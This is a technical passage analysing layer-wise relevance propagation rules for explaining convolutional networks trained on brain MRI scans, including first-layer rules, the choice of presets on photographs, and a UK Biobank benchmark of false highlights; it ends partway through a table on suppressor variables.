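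Scans also have a large, constant background. If the brain fills a quarter of the volume, the other three quarters of the voxels have the value −0.56. Each of these background voxels contributes little, but there are more than five million of them, and near the surface of the brain, the first-layer filters cover both background and tissue.

The choice between dataset-wide and per-scan constants also matters. ImageNet networks apply the same constants to every photograph, and Siegel and colleagues likewise applied the same constants to every scan. The background then has the same value in every scan, but tissue values still rise with overall brightness. If a scan were 20 per cent brighter, a voxel originally at 930 would have a standardised value of 2.13 instead of 1.68. This matters less in the UK Biobank, which used one scanner model, than in data pooled from several hospitals.

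Taylor and colleagues instead scaled each scan to unit variance separately. This removes differences in overall brightness but makes each voxel's value depend on the rest of the scan. Suppose all brain tissue has the same intensity and the software also subtracts each scan's mean. If the brain fills 30 per cent of the volume, the background is −0.65 and the tissue is 1.53. If it fills 20 per cent, the values are −0.50 and 2.00. Identical tissue would have a higher value in a smaller brain, and with equal slopes LRP-0 would give it more relevance. In a comparison of patients with healthy people, brain shrinkage could produce a difference in relevance throughout the tissue.

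### Rules for the first layer of a scan

Two of the four presets in the benchmark, EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1, treat the first layer like any other convolution. The z-plus rule was derived in deep Taylor decomposition for positive inputs only. According to its documentation, Zennit implements the rule as the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, and allows negative inputs. Relevance then depends on the sign of the contribution, which is the input times the weight, rather than on the sign of the weight alone. A background voxel of −0.56 with a weight of −0.2 makes a positive contribution of 0.112 and receives positive relevance. Zennit also separates contributions by sign when α = 2 and β = 1. Its gamma rule is generalised to handle negative inputs and matches the original gamma rule when all inputs are positive.

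A neuron that detects the edge of the brain shows how much the first-layer rule matters. Suppose it has a weight of −0.2 on a background voxel and 0.2 on a tissue voxel with an intensity of 930. The two shifts cancel, so the neuron has no bias on either scale. Its output is 0.449.

| First-layer rule | Share of the background voxel |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 or z-plus, raw inputs | 0% |
| LRP-0 or z-plus, standardised inputs | 25% |
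| Flat rule | 50% |
| Box rule, raw range 0 to 1,476 | 61% |
| Box rule, raw range 0 to 4,377 | 82% |
| Box rule, standardised range −3 to 3 | 43% |
| Box rule, range fixed at 0 for background voxels | 0% |

The box rule does not depend on where zero lies, as long as the bounds undergo the same standardisation as the input. For photographs, the bounds are easy to find. Zennit's tutorial standardises 0 and 1, the lowest and highest possible pixel values, and uses the results as the bounds.

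A scan has a natural lower bound, the background, but no natural upper bound. In the example, the background's share rises from 61 to 82 per cent if a single brighter voxel elsewhere sets the maximum, because a brighter background could then have lowered the output further. The relevance is defensible under the rule's definition, but it describes a bright object outside the head that may not appear in any scan in the data.

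An example in Zennit's documentation uses bounds of −3 and 3 for normally distributed random inputs. These bounds are unsuitable for the scans described here. The lower bound corresponds to a raw intensity of about −1,011, which is impossible, and some voxels may exceed the upper bound. With an upper bound of 3, a voxel with a value of 4 and a negative weight would have a negative numerator, although the rule is meant to produce only positive shares.

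Taylor and colleagues used the box rule in the first layer of their age network, with the highest and lowest input values as bounds. These could be the extremes of one scan, of the whole dataset or of each voxel position, and the choice can change the map. Their LRP maps highlighted the ventricles, while DeepLIFT highlighted the tissue around them. The box rule may have contributed to this difference, because it gives a dark voxel a large share of the relevance wherever its weight is negative. But the two methods also used different rules in the other layers, so the comparison cannot isolate the box rule's effect.

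Separate bounds for each voxel would suit registered scans better, and Zennit accepts bounds in the shape of the input. Outside the brain, both bounds can equal the background value, which gives those voxels no relevance. Inside, the bounds could be a low and a high percentile of the intensities at that position in the training scans, widened to include any value outside them. This follows from the formula, but tests would be needed to show whether it improves the maps.

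The w-square rule needs no input bounds because it divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. Zennit's documentation describes it as the most common choice for a first layer with unbounded inputs. The flat rule is the same rule with every weight set to one. Neither rule uses the voxel values, so they don't depend on where zero lies or how bright a voxel is, but they also don't distinguish tissue from empty background.

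Researchers can also delete all relevance outside the brain after the map is complete. This makes the map easier to read, but the remaining relevance no longer adds up to the network's output. The deletion may also hide something the network used. For example, a network that estimates age could measure shrinkage from the background between the brain and the edge of the space it usually fills.

### Whether extreme intensities explain the false highlights

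The algebra supports part of the hypothesis. Under LRP-0, a voxel's relevance is its value times its slope, so with equal slopes a voxel at 10 receives about six times as much as one at 1.68. The z-plus rule gives the same ratio within a filter if the weights are equal and positive. If a filter covers 343 voxels, one at 10 and the rest at 1.68, the bright voxel receives 1.7 per cent of the neuron's relevance and each of the others about 0.3 per cent.

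However, the hypothesis fits the ventricles poorly. With the reported constants, the darkest possible voxel has a value of −0.56, so only bright voxels can have values far from zero. Ventricular fluid is dark on T1-weighted scans, and its standardised values are probably among the closest to zero in the head. The brain stem contains a lot of white matter, which is bright on these scans, but so does much of the rest of the brain. Multiplying by the voxel value should therefore brighten white matter in general and leave the inside of the ventricles faint.

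Input times gradient multiplies each gradient directly by the standardised value, so its success is also evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis.

The first-layer division also cannot carry relevance far. Two voxels under the same filter, which is seven voxels wide in each direction, are at most about 10 millimetres apart. Siegel and colleagues counted a highlight as a false positive only if it lay more than 2 centimetres outside the target region, so the relevance behind it must already have been in the wrong area when it reached the first layer. A bright voxel could still concentrate faint relevance into a visible spot, although the smoothing applied before scoring would weaken this effect.

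Extreme intensities could do more harm through the activations in higher layers. A bright voxel or a sharp boundary can strongly activate the filters that respond to it, and these activations receive more relevance under the z-plus rule. If a boundary produces an activation of 4 and the target region an activation of 1, and both feed a neuron with equal positive weights, the boundary receives 80 per cent of that neuron's relevance. If another part of the network subtracts the boundary's effect, the z-plus rule leaves that subtraction out. This version of the hypothesis could explain highlights around the ventricles, but it depends less on standardisation than on lost negative contributions and strong contrast at boundaries, which also occurs in photographs.

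Using the flat rule in the first layer lowered the false-positive rates on all eight targets for which Siegel and colleagues list them, but some false highlights remained. This is consistent with voxel values contributing to them. However, the flat rule also spreads relevance evenly under each filter, so the improvement could come from smoothing. The rule leaves the activations in higher layers unchanged.

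Separating these effects requires an ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time. The easiest would be to fold the standardisation into the first layer and recompute the maps from raw scans. The network and its predictions would stay the same, so any change in the false highlights would come from the position of zero. Comparing the flat rule with a smoothed version of the original map would show how much of the rule's benefit comes from smoothing.

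Researchers could test the effect of extreme values by capping the brightest voxels and checking whether relevance in the ventricles and brain stem falls while the predictions stay nearly constant. If the predictions change as well, the network was using those voxels, and their relevance may have been correct. Capping is especially risky on the FLAIR scans in the lesion task, because white matter lesions appear abnormally bright in them.

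## How the presets were chosen on photographs

The four presets that did poorly on brain scans came from work on photographs and handwritten digits between 2015 and 2020. At first, researchers chose the rules by looking at the relevance maps. Later they measured how much relevance fell on a labelled object, or how quickly a class score dropped when they removed the most relevant pixels.

### From one rule to several

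Bach and colleagues applied a single rule to the whole network. They tested their digit maps by inverting relevant pixels, but for photographs they relied largely on readers judging the maps by eye. A year later, Samek, Montavon and colleagues recommended α = 2 and β = 1, partly because the maps looked sharp.

*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the visible faults of single rules in deeper networks. LRP-0 and the epsilon rule worked well in shallow networks but gave overly complex maps in deep ones. The alpha-beta rule gave clean maps, but they were nearly the same for every class. Researchers therefore began to use different rules at different depths.

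*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview chapter by Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), gives guidance on choosing a rule for each layer. Pahde and colleagues cite it as a source for EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1. The accompanying tutorial from TU Berlin (2019) demonstrates the method on a network for handwritten digits and on VGG-16, a network for photographs.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a usual recipe that matches the four presets later applied to brain scans, except that some researchers used LRP-0 instead of the epsilon rule, or the box rule instead of the flat rule. Researchers had adopted this recipe based only on human observation, so Kohlbrenner and colleagues set out to measure its effect.

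### Relevance inside a box

The photographs came from two datasets in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Pascal VOC 2007 supplied about 10,000 images, which often show several kinds of object. Each class present in an image got its own relevance map, giving about 15,000 maps in total. The network for these images was CaffeNet, a fairly shallow classifier. The second dataset was the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which have one labelled class each, and the network was the deeper VGG-16.

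For each map, they added up the positive relevance inside the object's box and divided it by all the positive relevance in the image. This ratio, μ, is relevance mass accuracy with negative relevance left out. Large objects score well by chance, so they also calculated a version weighted by size:

μ_w = μ · (area of the image / area of the box)

If half the positive relevance falls in a box that covers a quarter of the image, μ is 0.5 and μ_w is 2. A map with equal relevance everywhere always has a μ_w of 1.

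| Rules | Pascal VOC: μ | Pascal VOC: μ_w | ImageNet: μ | ImageNet: μ_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.532 | 2.72 | 0.714 | 1.90 |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | 0.504 | 2.48 | 0.693 | 1.80 |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.535 | 2.60 | 0.690 | 1.70 |
| EpsilonPlus | 0.539 | 2.66 | 0.690 | 1.70 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 0.480 | 2.13 | 0.632 | 1.35 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 in every layer | 0.452 | 1.84 | 0.706 | 1.70 |
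| Z-plus in every layer | 0.403 | 1.49 | 0.699 | 1.61 |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 | 1.00 |

(The published table gives two ImageNet rows the same label, so the assignment of 1.80 to EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 and 1.70 to the uniform rule is an inference.)

On Pascal VOC, every composite beat every uniform rule. The results were closer on ImageNet, where the best composite reached a μ of 0.714 and applying the z-plus rule in every layer gave 0.699, slightly more than the two composites that use it only in the convolutions. The size-weighted scores separate the methods more clearly because every method does well when the box covers more than half the image.

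The ranking of the uniform rules differed between two photograph datasets. LRP-0 beat both uniform alpha-beta settings on Pascal VOC but came last on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's decline on ImageNet to the greater depth of VGG-16, which makes gradients noisier. They attribute the alpha-beta rule's poor results on Pascal VOC to images with several classes, since the rule tends to highlight every object. Both the network and the images differed between the datasets, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

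### What a localization score rewards

A high μ is evidence of a faithful map only if the network relied on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues acknowledged that both networks were trained to name objects, not to locate them, and that both datasets contain backgrounds that correlate with the class. To check whether the networks relied on the object, they covered either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more, especially when the object was small.

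This supports the assumption on average, but not for each image. For example, a classifier may recognise a boat partly by the water around it. If 40 per cent of the evidence comes from the water, a faithful map has a μ of about 0.6. A map that assigns no relevance to the water has a μ of 1, although it omits part of the reason for the prediction.

A map can also get a perfect score without showing which part of the object mattered. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a map that highlights a whole handwritten 3 without indicating which strokes were important. A map that traced only the object's outline would score just as well, as long as the outline was inside the box.

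The ImageNet results suggest that maps can score well without depending much on the class. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also tested Guided Backprop, a gradient method that removes negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. In their example photograph of a dog and a cat, Guided Backprop and the uniform z-plus rule highlighted much the same areas for both animals. On ImageNet, the two methods still had μ values of 0.710 and 0.699, close to the best composite's 0.714. On Pascal VOC, where a map must often separate one object from another, both scored well below the composites.

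Leaving out negative relevance creates a further bias. Suppose an object has a total relevance of 5, all positive, and LRP-0 covers the background with positive speckles that add up to 10 and negative speckles that add up to −10. The background's net relevance is zero, but only positive relevance counts toward the score, so μ is 5/(5 + 10), or 0.33. A rule that gives the background no relevance scores 1. Adding up relevance over small patches before scoring would remove much of this difference.

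The same effect may explain why the flat rule helped only one kind of composite. The flat rule spreads relevance over each filter's area, where positive and negative values can cancel. On Pascal VOC, it raised μ_w from 2.48 to 2.72 when the convolutions used α = 2 and β = 1, which produces many negative values, but lowered μ_w slightly, from 2.66 to 2.60, when they used the z-plus rule.

Dropping negative contributions did not always improve the scores, however. Without the flat rule, EpsilonPlus scored higher than EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 on Pascal VOC but not on ImageNet. A measure that ignores negative relevance doesn't test whether a rule places that relevance correctly, so it is a poor guide to whether the rule should keep it.

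### The best setting depends on the measure

Pahde and colleagues searched more systematically, using the gamma rule on a VGG-13 network with batch normalization. They divided the layers into four groups: early, middle and late convolutions, and the fully connected layers. Each group's gamma could be 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10. They tried all 1,296 combinations with and without canonization, for a total of 2,592 settings.

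They reused the measures from their canonization experiments: localization, faithfulness (the perturbation test), robustness to small changes in the image, and randomization (the comparison with another class's map). They also measured complexity, preferring maps that concentrated relevance in few pixels.

The best combination of gamma values differed for localization, faithfulness and complexity, but all three scored better with high gamma in the early layers. Robustness depended mainly on gamma in the early convolutions, and randomization mostly on gamma in the fully connected layers. Pahde and colleagues plotted the effect of each layer group's gamma as an average over the 216 combinations of values for the other three groups, so a value that works well only in certain combinations would be hard to see.

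*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) explains why the measures disagree. Raising γ reduces noise but also makes the maps for different classes more alike. The noise reduction can be seen in a neuron whose inputs contribute 5 and −4. LRP-0 splits a relevance of 1 into 5 and −4, so the absolute values sum to 9. The sum falls to 7.7 with γ = 0.04 and to 4.2 with γ = 0.3. If ten layers all amplified relevance this much, the sum could grow 3.5 billion-fold under LRP-0 but only 1.7 million-fold with γ = 0.3.

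To measure both effects, Maess and colleagues put the maps for all classes of one image into a matrix, with one column per class, and scaled each column to add up to 1. They then calculated the matrix's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the strength of its separate patterns in decreasing order. A large σ₁ means that the maps can be noisy. If all the other singular values are zero, every class has the same map. Their score combines the two:

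SSM = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁

Identical maps get the lowest possible score, 1. They applied this score and two others to VGG-16 and to a small network for handwritten digits, using 100 images for each. On VGG-16, they followed the overview chapter, using the gamma rule in the first three blocks of layers and the box rule in the first layer.

| Measure | Best gamma, VGG-16 on photographs | Best gamma, digit network |
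|---|---|---|
| SSM | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fall in score as relevant pixels are removed | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Concentration of relevance in few pixels (low entropy) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On photographs, the pixel-removal test thus favoured a gamma at which Maess and colleagues say maps may no longer distinguish one class's features from another's. Even at the best setting, the SSM for VGG-16 was only 1.24, which means the other 999 patterns together had about half the squared strength of the first. The maps for different classes therefore still had much in common. Maess and colleagues advise caution in drawing general conclusions from any one measure.

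### Tests that remove pixels

Pixel-removal tests avoid one objection to the localization scores because they do not use boxes or outlines. As in the perturbation test from the canonization experiments, a map scores well if it highlights what the network used, whether that belongs to the object or the background.

Binder and colleagues ran such tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for the 2026 version of their study of averaged LRP maps. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2-S, and a transformer, SwinV2-Tiny. Faithfulness worsened when beta was too high and when gamma was too low. Both results support limiting the influence of negative contributions. The curves compare suitable values with extreme ones, so they show that the extremes are worse but don't identify a single best value.

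For SwinV2-Tiny, Binder and colleagues present a gamma of 10 as too low and one of 1,000 as appropriate. At 1,000, the gamma rule is practically the same as the z-plus rule. In the pixel-removal test by Maess and colleagues on VGG-16, the best gamma was more than 3,000 times smaller. The two results don't contradict each other, because VGG-16 is a different kind of network and the test used gamma in only some of its layers. But a value that works for one network can't be assumed to suit another.

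Removing the most relevant pixels first also reveals little about negative evidence. Suppose three regions contribute 5, 1 and −4 to a score of 2. A map that gives them relevances of 5, 1 and −4 ranks them in the same order as a map that gives them 5, 1 and 0. Both maps therefore produce the same curve, although the second gives no relevance to a region that lowered the score by 4. Maess and colleagues stopped after removing 5 per cent of the features, so they would normally not have reached such regions. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first tests negative relevance better, because the score should rise if the map has placed that relevance correctly.

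### The case for composites

Good-looking maps and high localization scores are not the only evidence for composites. Pahde and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison between EpsilonPlus and Excitation Backprop, which amounts to using the z-plus rule in every layer. All the networks classified ImageNet photographs and were canonized. A larger fall in score is better, and so is a lower similarity between the maps for two classes.

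| Network | Fall in score: z-plus throughout, EpsilonPlus | Similarity between classes: z-plus throughout, EpsilonPlus |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36, 0.39 | 1.00, 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29, 0.30 | 0.97, 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.27, 0.30 | 1.00, 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.31, 0.33 | 0.89, 0.48 |

EpsilonPlus did better on both measures for all four networks. The gains in faithfulness are small, but they don't depend on an object's outline. The gains in class specificity are large, even for ResNet-18, which has only one fully connected layer, like the ResNet-50 used on brain scans. However, some of the drop in similarity could come from reversed signs, since the epsilon rule can pass negative relevance into the convolutions, and the same pattern with opposite signs would count as different.

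In a ReLU network, a gamma near zero gives nearly the same map as input times gradient. Maess and colleagues and Binder and colleagues both found that higher values gave maps that were more faithful to the class score. These results give researchers another good reason to prefer a composite to LRP-0 in every layer when they explain an ImageNet classifier.

The developers of LRP also do not present any preset as final. Anders and colleagues designed Zennit so that users could fit the rules to a model or to parts of it, which they consider highly important for good results. They criticise other software for making this difficult. Pahde and colleagues likewise describe the rules as adjustable to both the task and the network. On this view, a default preset that fails on brain scans is badly adjusted, and its failure is not evidence against composites in general.

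This is a fair defence of the method, but users need a way to tell better maps from worse ones before they can adjust the rules. For photographs, thousands of labelled boxes and networks with a thousand classes make several tests possible. Without a comparable test for scans, users may adjust the rules until the map highlights the region they expected.

### Small, diffuse and graded targets

Many brain structures are far smaller than the small objects in these photographs. Kohlbrenner and colleagues reported separate scores for objects whose bounding boxes cover at most a quarter of the image. On average, these boxes covered 10 per cent of the image in Pascal VOC and 13 per cent in ImageNet, whereas a structure of 4,000 voxels fills 0.4 per cent of a brain of a million voxels. For these small objects, the best composite put only 31 per cent of its positive relevance inside the box on Pascal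 VOC and 40 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 24 per cent for LRP-0 on both. A composite that puts most of its positive relevance outside a small object in a photograph may do the same with a small structure in a scan.

When the target is diffuse, such as ageing, which affects tissue throughout the brain, no bounding box can separate relevant from irrelevant voxels. Measures that reward concentrated relevance, for example by favouring low entropy, would rank a map with a few bright spots above one that correctly shows a weak influence everywhere. Removing pixels is also less informative, because the remaining tissue may contain enough information to keep the estimate nearly unchanged.

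When the output is a matter of degree, negative relevance is half of the explanation, but μ and the usual pixel-removal test mostly leave it out. A regression network with a single output also has no second class to compare maps with, so the matrix used by Maess and colleagues would have only one column and the SSM would equal 1 at every gamma. They allow the matrix to be built from a layer of internal features instead, which would restore the comparison, but their experiments used only classifiers.

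## The test on 45,000 brain scans with known signal sources

Researchers can compare a relevance map of a photograph with the outline of the labelled object, but an ordinary brain scan has no such outline because nobody knows in advance which tissue a network will use. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found that LRP is the second most common attribution method for volumetric scans and that most studies judge the maps by visual inspection or expert interpretation. In a benchmark posted in August 2025, Siegel and colleagues instead built prediction tasks in which they controlled where the signal came from.

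### Changing the target instead of the image

Earlier tests used scans with artificial lesions inserted. Siegel and colleagues rejected this approach because a network then learns to detect the insertion, and the result may not apply to real anatomy. They left the scans unchanged and altered the number the network had to predict.

The scans came from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Software had removed the skull and aligned each head to a common template. For most tasks, about 45,700 people had usable data, with 80 per cent in the training set and 10 per cent each in the validation and test sets. A separate 3D ResNet-50 was trained on each task for 150,000 steps of eight scans, or about 33 passes through the training data.

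The UK Biobank also supplies automatic measurements of each brain, and Siegel and colleagues chose ten of them as targets:

- the average intensity of the pallidum and of the putamen, two small structures deep in the brain
- the volumes of the hippocampus, the caudate (another deep structure), the brain stem and a lateral ventricle
- the thickness of two folds of the cortex, the postcentral gyrus and the short insular gyrus
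- the surface area of two folds above the eyes, the orbital gyrus and the gyrus rectus.

The raw measurements vary together with head size, age and other brain-wide factors, which would have allowed the shortcuts described earlier. The correction removed this shared variation in four steps.

1. For each target, collect many other measurements of the brain, 99 for the deep structures and 444 for the cortex, and discard any that describe the target structure itself.
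2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements (components) that account for the most variation between people.
3. Predict the raw target from the leading components by linear regression, and keep only the part that the regression can't explain: corrected target = raw target − (b₀ + b₁PC₁ + … + bₖPCₖ).
4. Increase the number of components, k, until the voxels that correlate with the corrected target lie mostly in the target region.

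Siegel and colleagues judged the last step by eye, which they acknowledge is subjective. The volumes needed 15 to 55 components and the surface areas 145 to 425. A corrected target is also more abstract than a volume in millilitres.

### The masking check

To check that the signal was local, Siegel and colleagues set the target region to zero in every scan and trained new networks on the result, using a smaller ResNet with 18 layers. The table gives R², the fraction of the variation in the target that a network explained, and the share of significantly correlated voxels that fell within the target's mask after correction. Before correction, that share was between 6 and 42 per cent.

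| Target | R², raw target | R², corrected target | R², corrected target with region masked | Correlated voxels inside mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum intensity | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Putamen intensity | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Hippocampus volume | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Caudate volume | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Postcentral thickness | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% |
| Short insular thickness | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 52% |
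| Gyrus rectus area | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Orbital gyrus area | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 96% |
| Lateral ventricle volume | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Brain stem volume | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 45% |

After masking, the rest of the brain predicted almost nothing for nine of the ten targets. The exception was the brain stem, with an R² of 0.31. A network could still infer much of its volume from elsewhere in the brain, so relevance outside the brain stem isn't necessarily an error. The two thickness targets passed the masking check, but about half of the voxels that correlated with them lay outside the mask.

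Siegel and colleagues masked a margin along with each region, but the manuscript gives its width as 20 mm in the main description and 2 mm in the appendix. For a round structure of 4,000 voxels, a 2 mm margin brings the masked volume to about 7,000 voxels, and a 20 mm margin brings it to about 111,000, which is more than a tenth of a brain of a million voxels.

If the margin was 2 mm, the check shows that even the tissue right next to the structure cannot predict the target without it. If the margin was 20 mm, the tissue between 2 and 20 mm away might still be informative. Either width supports the false-positive rate, which counts only highlights more than 2 cm from the region. Relevance mass accuracy uses a 2 mm margin, so if the masking margin was 20 mm, this metric might penalise maps for highlighting neighbouring tissue that was informative.

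### Artificial diseases, lesions and age

Three further stages made the tasks more realistic. In the second stage, Siegel and colleagues defined two artificial diseases by combining corrected measurements. A person had the first disease if their gyrus rectus area was above the 60th percentile and their caudate volume was at or below the 40th. The second disease combined a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. The researchers excluded people who fell between the two percentiles on either measurement, which left about 29,000 people for each disease, a quarter of them patients.

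The networks correctly classified 83 per cent of people for the first disease and 80 per cent for the second. Labelling everyone a control would have been correct for about 75 per cent. The second network was therefore only about five percentage points better than that baseline, so its maps explain a weak model.

The third task was to estimate the total volume of white matter lesions from FLAIR scans. The network's estimates explained 93 per cent of the variation. Lesions vary in location and extent between people, so Siegel and colleagues compared each map with an automatically drawn mask of that person's lesions.

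The last task was estimating age, for which the true location of the signal is unknown. Siegel and colleagues ranked 101 brain regions by relevance and counted how many of the top 17 were among 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing. A random ranking would match about three. They call this a plausibility check, because a network might use signs of age other than those in the literature.

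### Scoring the maps

Siegel and colleagues smoothed the absolute values over 4 mm, scaled each map to its 99th percentile, and removed everything below that percentile. They then used three measures.

*Relevance mass accuracy* here counts only the remaining relevance, and the target region includes the 2 mm margin. The lesion masks had no margin.

The *true-positive rate* is the percentage of people for whom the target was among the three most relevant brain regions. A region's relevance was the 99th percentile of the map's values within it.

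The *false-positive rate*, as Siegel and colleagues describe it, is the percentage of cases in which a map has at least one false positive. A value counts as a false positive if it lies outside the region with a 2 cm margin and exceeds the 99th percentile of the map's values inside that region. A rate of 0.68 therefore means that 68 per cent of the maps had at least one bright spot far from the target, but it does not measure the size of the spots.

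The cut at the 99th percentile leaves many voxels outside the target. It seems to apply to the whole volume, because Siegel and colleagues justify a lower cut for photographs on the grounds that such images contain proportionally less background. In a scan with 7.2 million voxels, it would keep about 72,000, some ten times as many as in the 4,000-voxel structure and its 2 mm margin combined. A map can therefore reach a high relevance mass accuracy only if its values are much higher inside the target than in the other remaining voxels. Siegel and colleagues chose the 99th percentile because it gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. Using the best cut for each task and method hardly changed the results.

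### False positives under the four presets

The test used the presets from Zennit 0.5.1, with its default parameters and its canonizer for ResNets. Siegel and colleagues list false-positive rates for eight targets, but not for the brain stem or the ventricle.

| Target | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | EpsilonPlus | EpsilonPlusFlat | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum intensity | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
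| Putamen intensity | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Caudate volume | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus volume | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Short insular thickness | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Postcentral thickness | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus area | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus area | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

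Every preset did worse than SmoothGrad on every target. With EpsilonPlus, 99 per cent of the maps for the short insular gyrus had a false highlight, compared with 4 per cent for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad placed the target among the top three regions in at least 99 per cent of cases for each of the eight targets.

Poor model performance does not explain the pattern. The caudate was the easiest target to predict, yet more than half of its EpsilonPlus maps had a false highlight, compared with only 15 per cent for the gyrus rectus, which was much harder to predict. The two thickness targets had by far the highest rates, and they also had the most correlated voxels outside the mask of any targets in the table. SmoothGrad's highest rate, 0.22, was for the postcentral gyrus. Part of the excess for these targets may therefore reflect real information outside the mask, but this can't account for the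 gap between the methods, since all of them explained the same networks.

LRP's false highlights often appeared on both sides of the brain, although most of the targets describe only one side. The network may have used real information from the opposite side. When Siegel and colleagues corrected the volume of the left hippocampus, they excluded measurements of both hippocampi from the correction set. The correction therefore did not directly remove the variation the two hippocampi share, and a network could use either one. The low R² after masking suggests that the masks covered both sides or that the opposite side carried little usable information. If the masks covered both sides, a highlight in the opposite hippocampus would count as correct.

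For LRP, the study's most informative comparison is with input times gradient, which performed well and is equivalent to using LRP-0 in every layer. The epsilon rule in the presets' last layer is nearly the same as LRP-0, so the presets differ from input times gradient mainly in their rules for the convolutions, which probably cause the false highlights.

SmoothGrad had higher average relevance mass accuracy than every LRP preset, with p-values below 0.00001 in pairwise comparisons. These p-values account for variation between people, but not for how much the result would vary with other brain regions or newly trained networks. Each test set included thousands of people, so even a small difference would be statistically significant.

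### Photographs and a second architecture

Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on ImageNet with a pretrained 2D ResNet-50. They started from 12,419 object outlines and dropped those that filled more than half the image, which left 7,769. The ranking reversed, with the LRP presets doing well on photographs and SmoothGrad doing comparatively poorly.

Siegel and colleagues take this reversal as evidence of a *domain mismatch*, meaning that the methods rely on properties of photographs that brain scans lack. The comparison supports this, but more than the kind of image changed:

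| | Brain scans | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Task | mostly regression | classification |
| Relevance scored | absolute values | positive values only |
| Smoothing before scoring | 4 mm | none listed |
| Values kept | top 1 per cent | top 5 per cent |
| Targets | mostly small regions | objects filling up to half the image |

Two of these differences could have lowered SmoothGrad's score on photographs. Gradient maps are speckled and benefit from smoothing. Also, a gradient's sign shows only whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. A dark nose may be strong evidence for a dog and still have a negative gradient, because brightening it would lower the score. Keeping only positive values therefore discards part of what SmoothGrad found on the object. This step suits LRP better, because a positive LRP value is meant to indicate evidence for the class.

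The figures that compare the methods also rescale each row of scores so that the worst method is at the bottom of the colour scale and the best is at the top. This shows the ranking clearly but hides how large the differences are.

Siegel and colleagues repeated the main analysis with 3D DenseNet-121 networks, using the same training settings and the canonization designed for DenseNets. SmoothGrad again did well in all stages, and LRP again failed to align well with the known regions. LRP's failure is therefore not limited to ResNets, although both architectures are convolutional and were trained on the same scans.

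### The contradictory maps for multiple sclerosis

Siegel and colleagues compared patients with multiple sclerosis with healthy people matched on sex, age, education, income, local deprivation and genetic background. The network estimated age from FLAIR scans. They smoothed each relevance map over 8 mm, divided it by its 99th percentile, and tested voxel by voxel whether relevance differed between the groups.

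LRP, Excitation Backprop, Guided Backprop and GradCAM, which uses the coarse activations of a late convolutional layer, assigned more importance to the region around the ventricles in patients. DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad and input times gradient assigned it less. Within the LRP family, the z-plus rule belongs to the first group and LRP-0 to the second.

A second network with different random starting weights produced the same conflict, which makes it hard to choose a method by its stability. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) compared seven measures of map quality on brain scans and found that only one, the stability of maps across random training initialisations, agreed consistently with clinical evidence. In the multiple sclerosis comparison, though, both groups of methods were stable across the two networks and still gave conflicting results.

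SmoothGrad and input times gradient located known signals better in the benchmark, which is a reason to trust the second group more. If they are also right here, the network had learned to discount changes caused by the disease. Siegel and colleagues suggest that it could have learned this from people in the training data with undiagnosed disease.

It is also possible that the first camp's maps mark multiple sclerosis lesions rather than enlarged ventricles, the proposed explanation. LRP highlighted the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, and the region around the ventricles. Lesions often occur in both places and look bright on FLAIR scans. Comparing the maps with each patient's lesion mask would be a simple way to check.

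### Suppressor variables

The benchmark treats relevance far from the target region as an error. This is justified only if the network doesn't need information from those distant areas, and the correction may have made that information necessary.

Tissue outside the region would then act as a suppressor variable. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH, 2020), suppression in brain scans means that voxels with little predictive information of their own may get a strong weight because the model uses them to cancel noise.

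Suppose the raw volume of a hippocampus is the sum of a brain-wide part with a variance of 3 and an independent local part with a variance of 1. The corrected target is the local part alone. A network can then see different things depending on which tissue is available:

| Available tissue | What the network can measure | Best possible R² |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the brain only | brain-wide part | 0 |
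| Hippocampus only | sum of both parts | 0.25 |
| Both | both parts separately | 1 |

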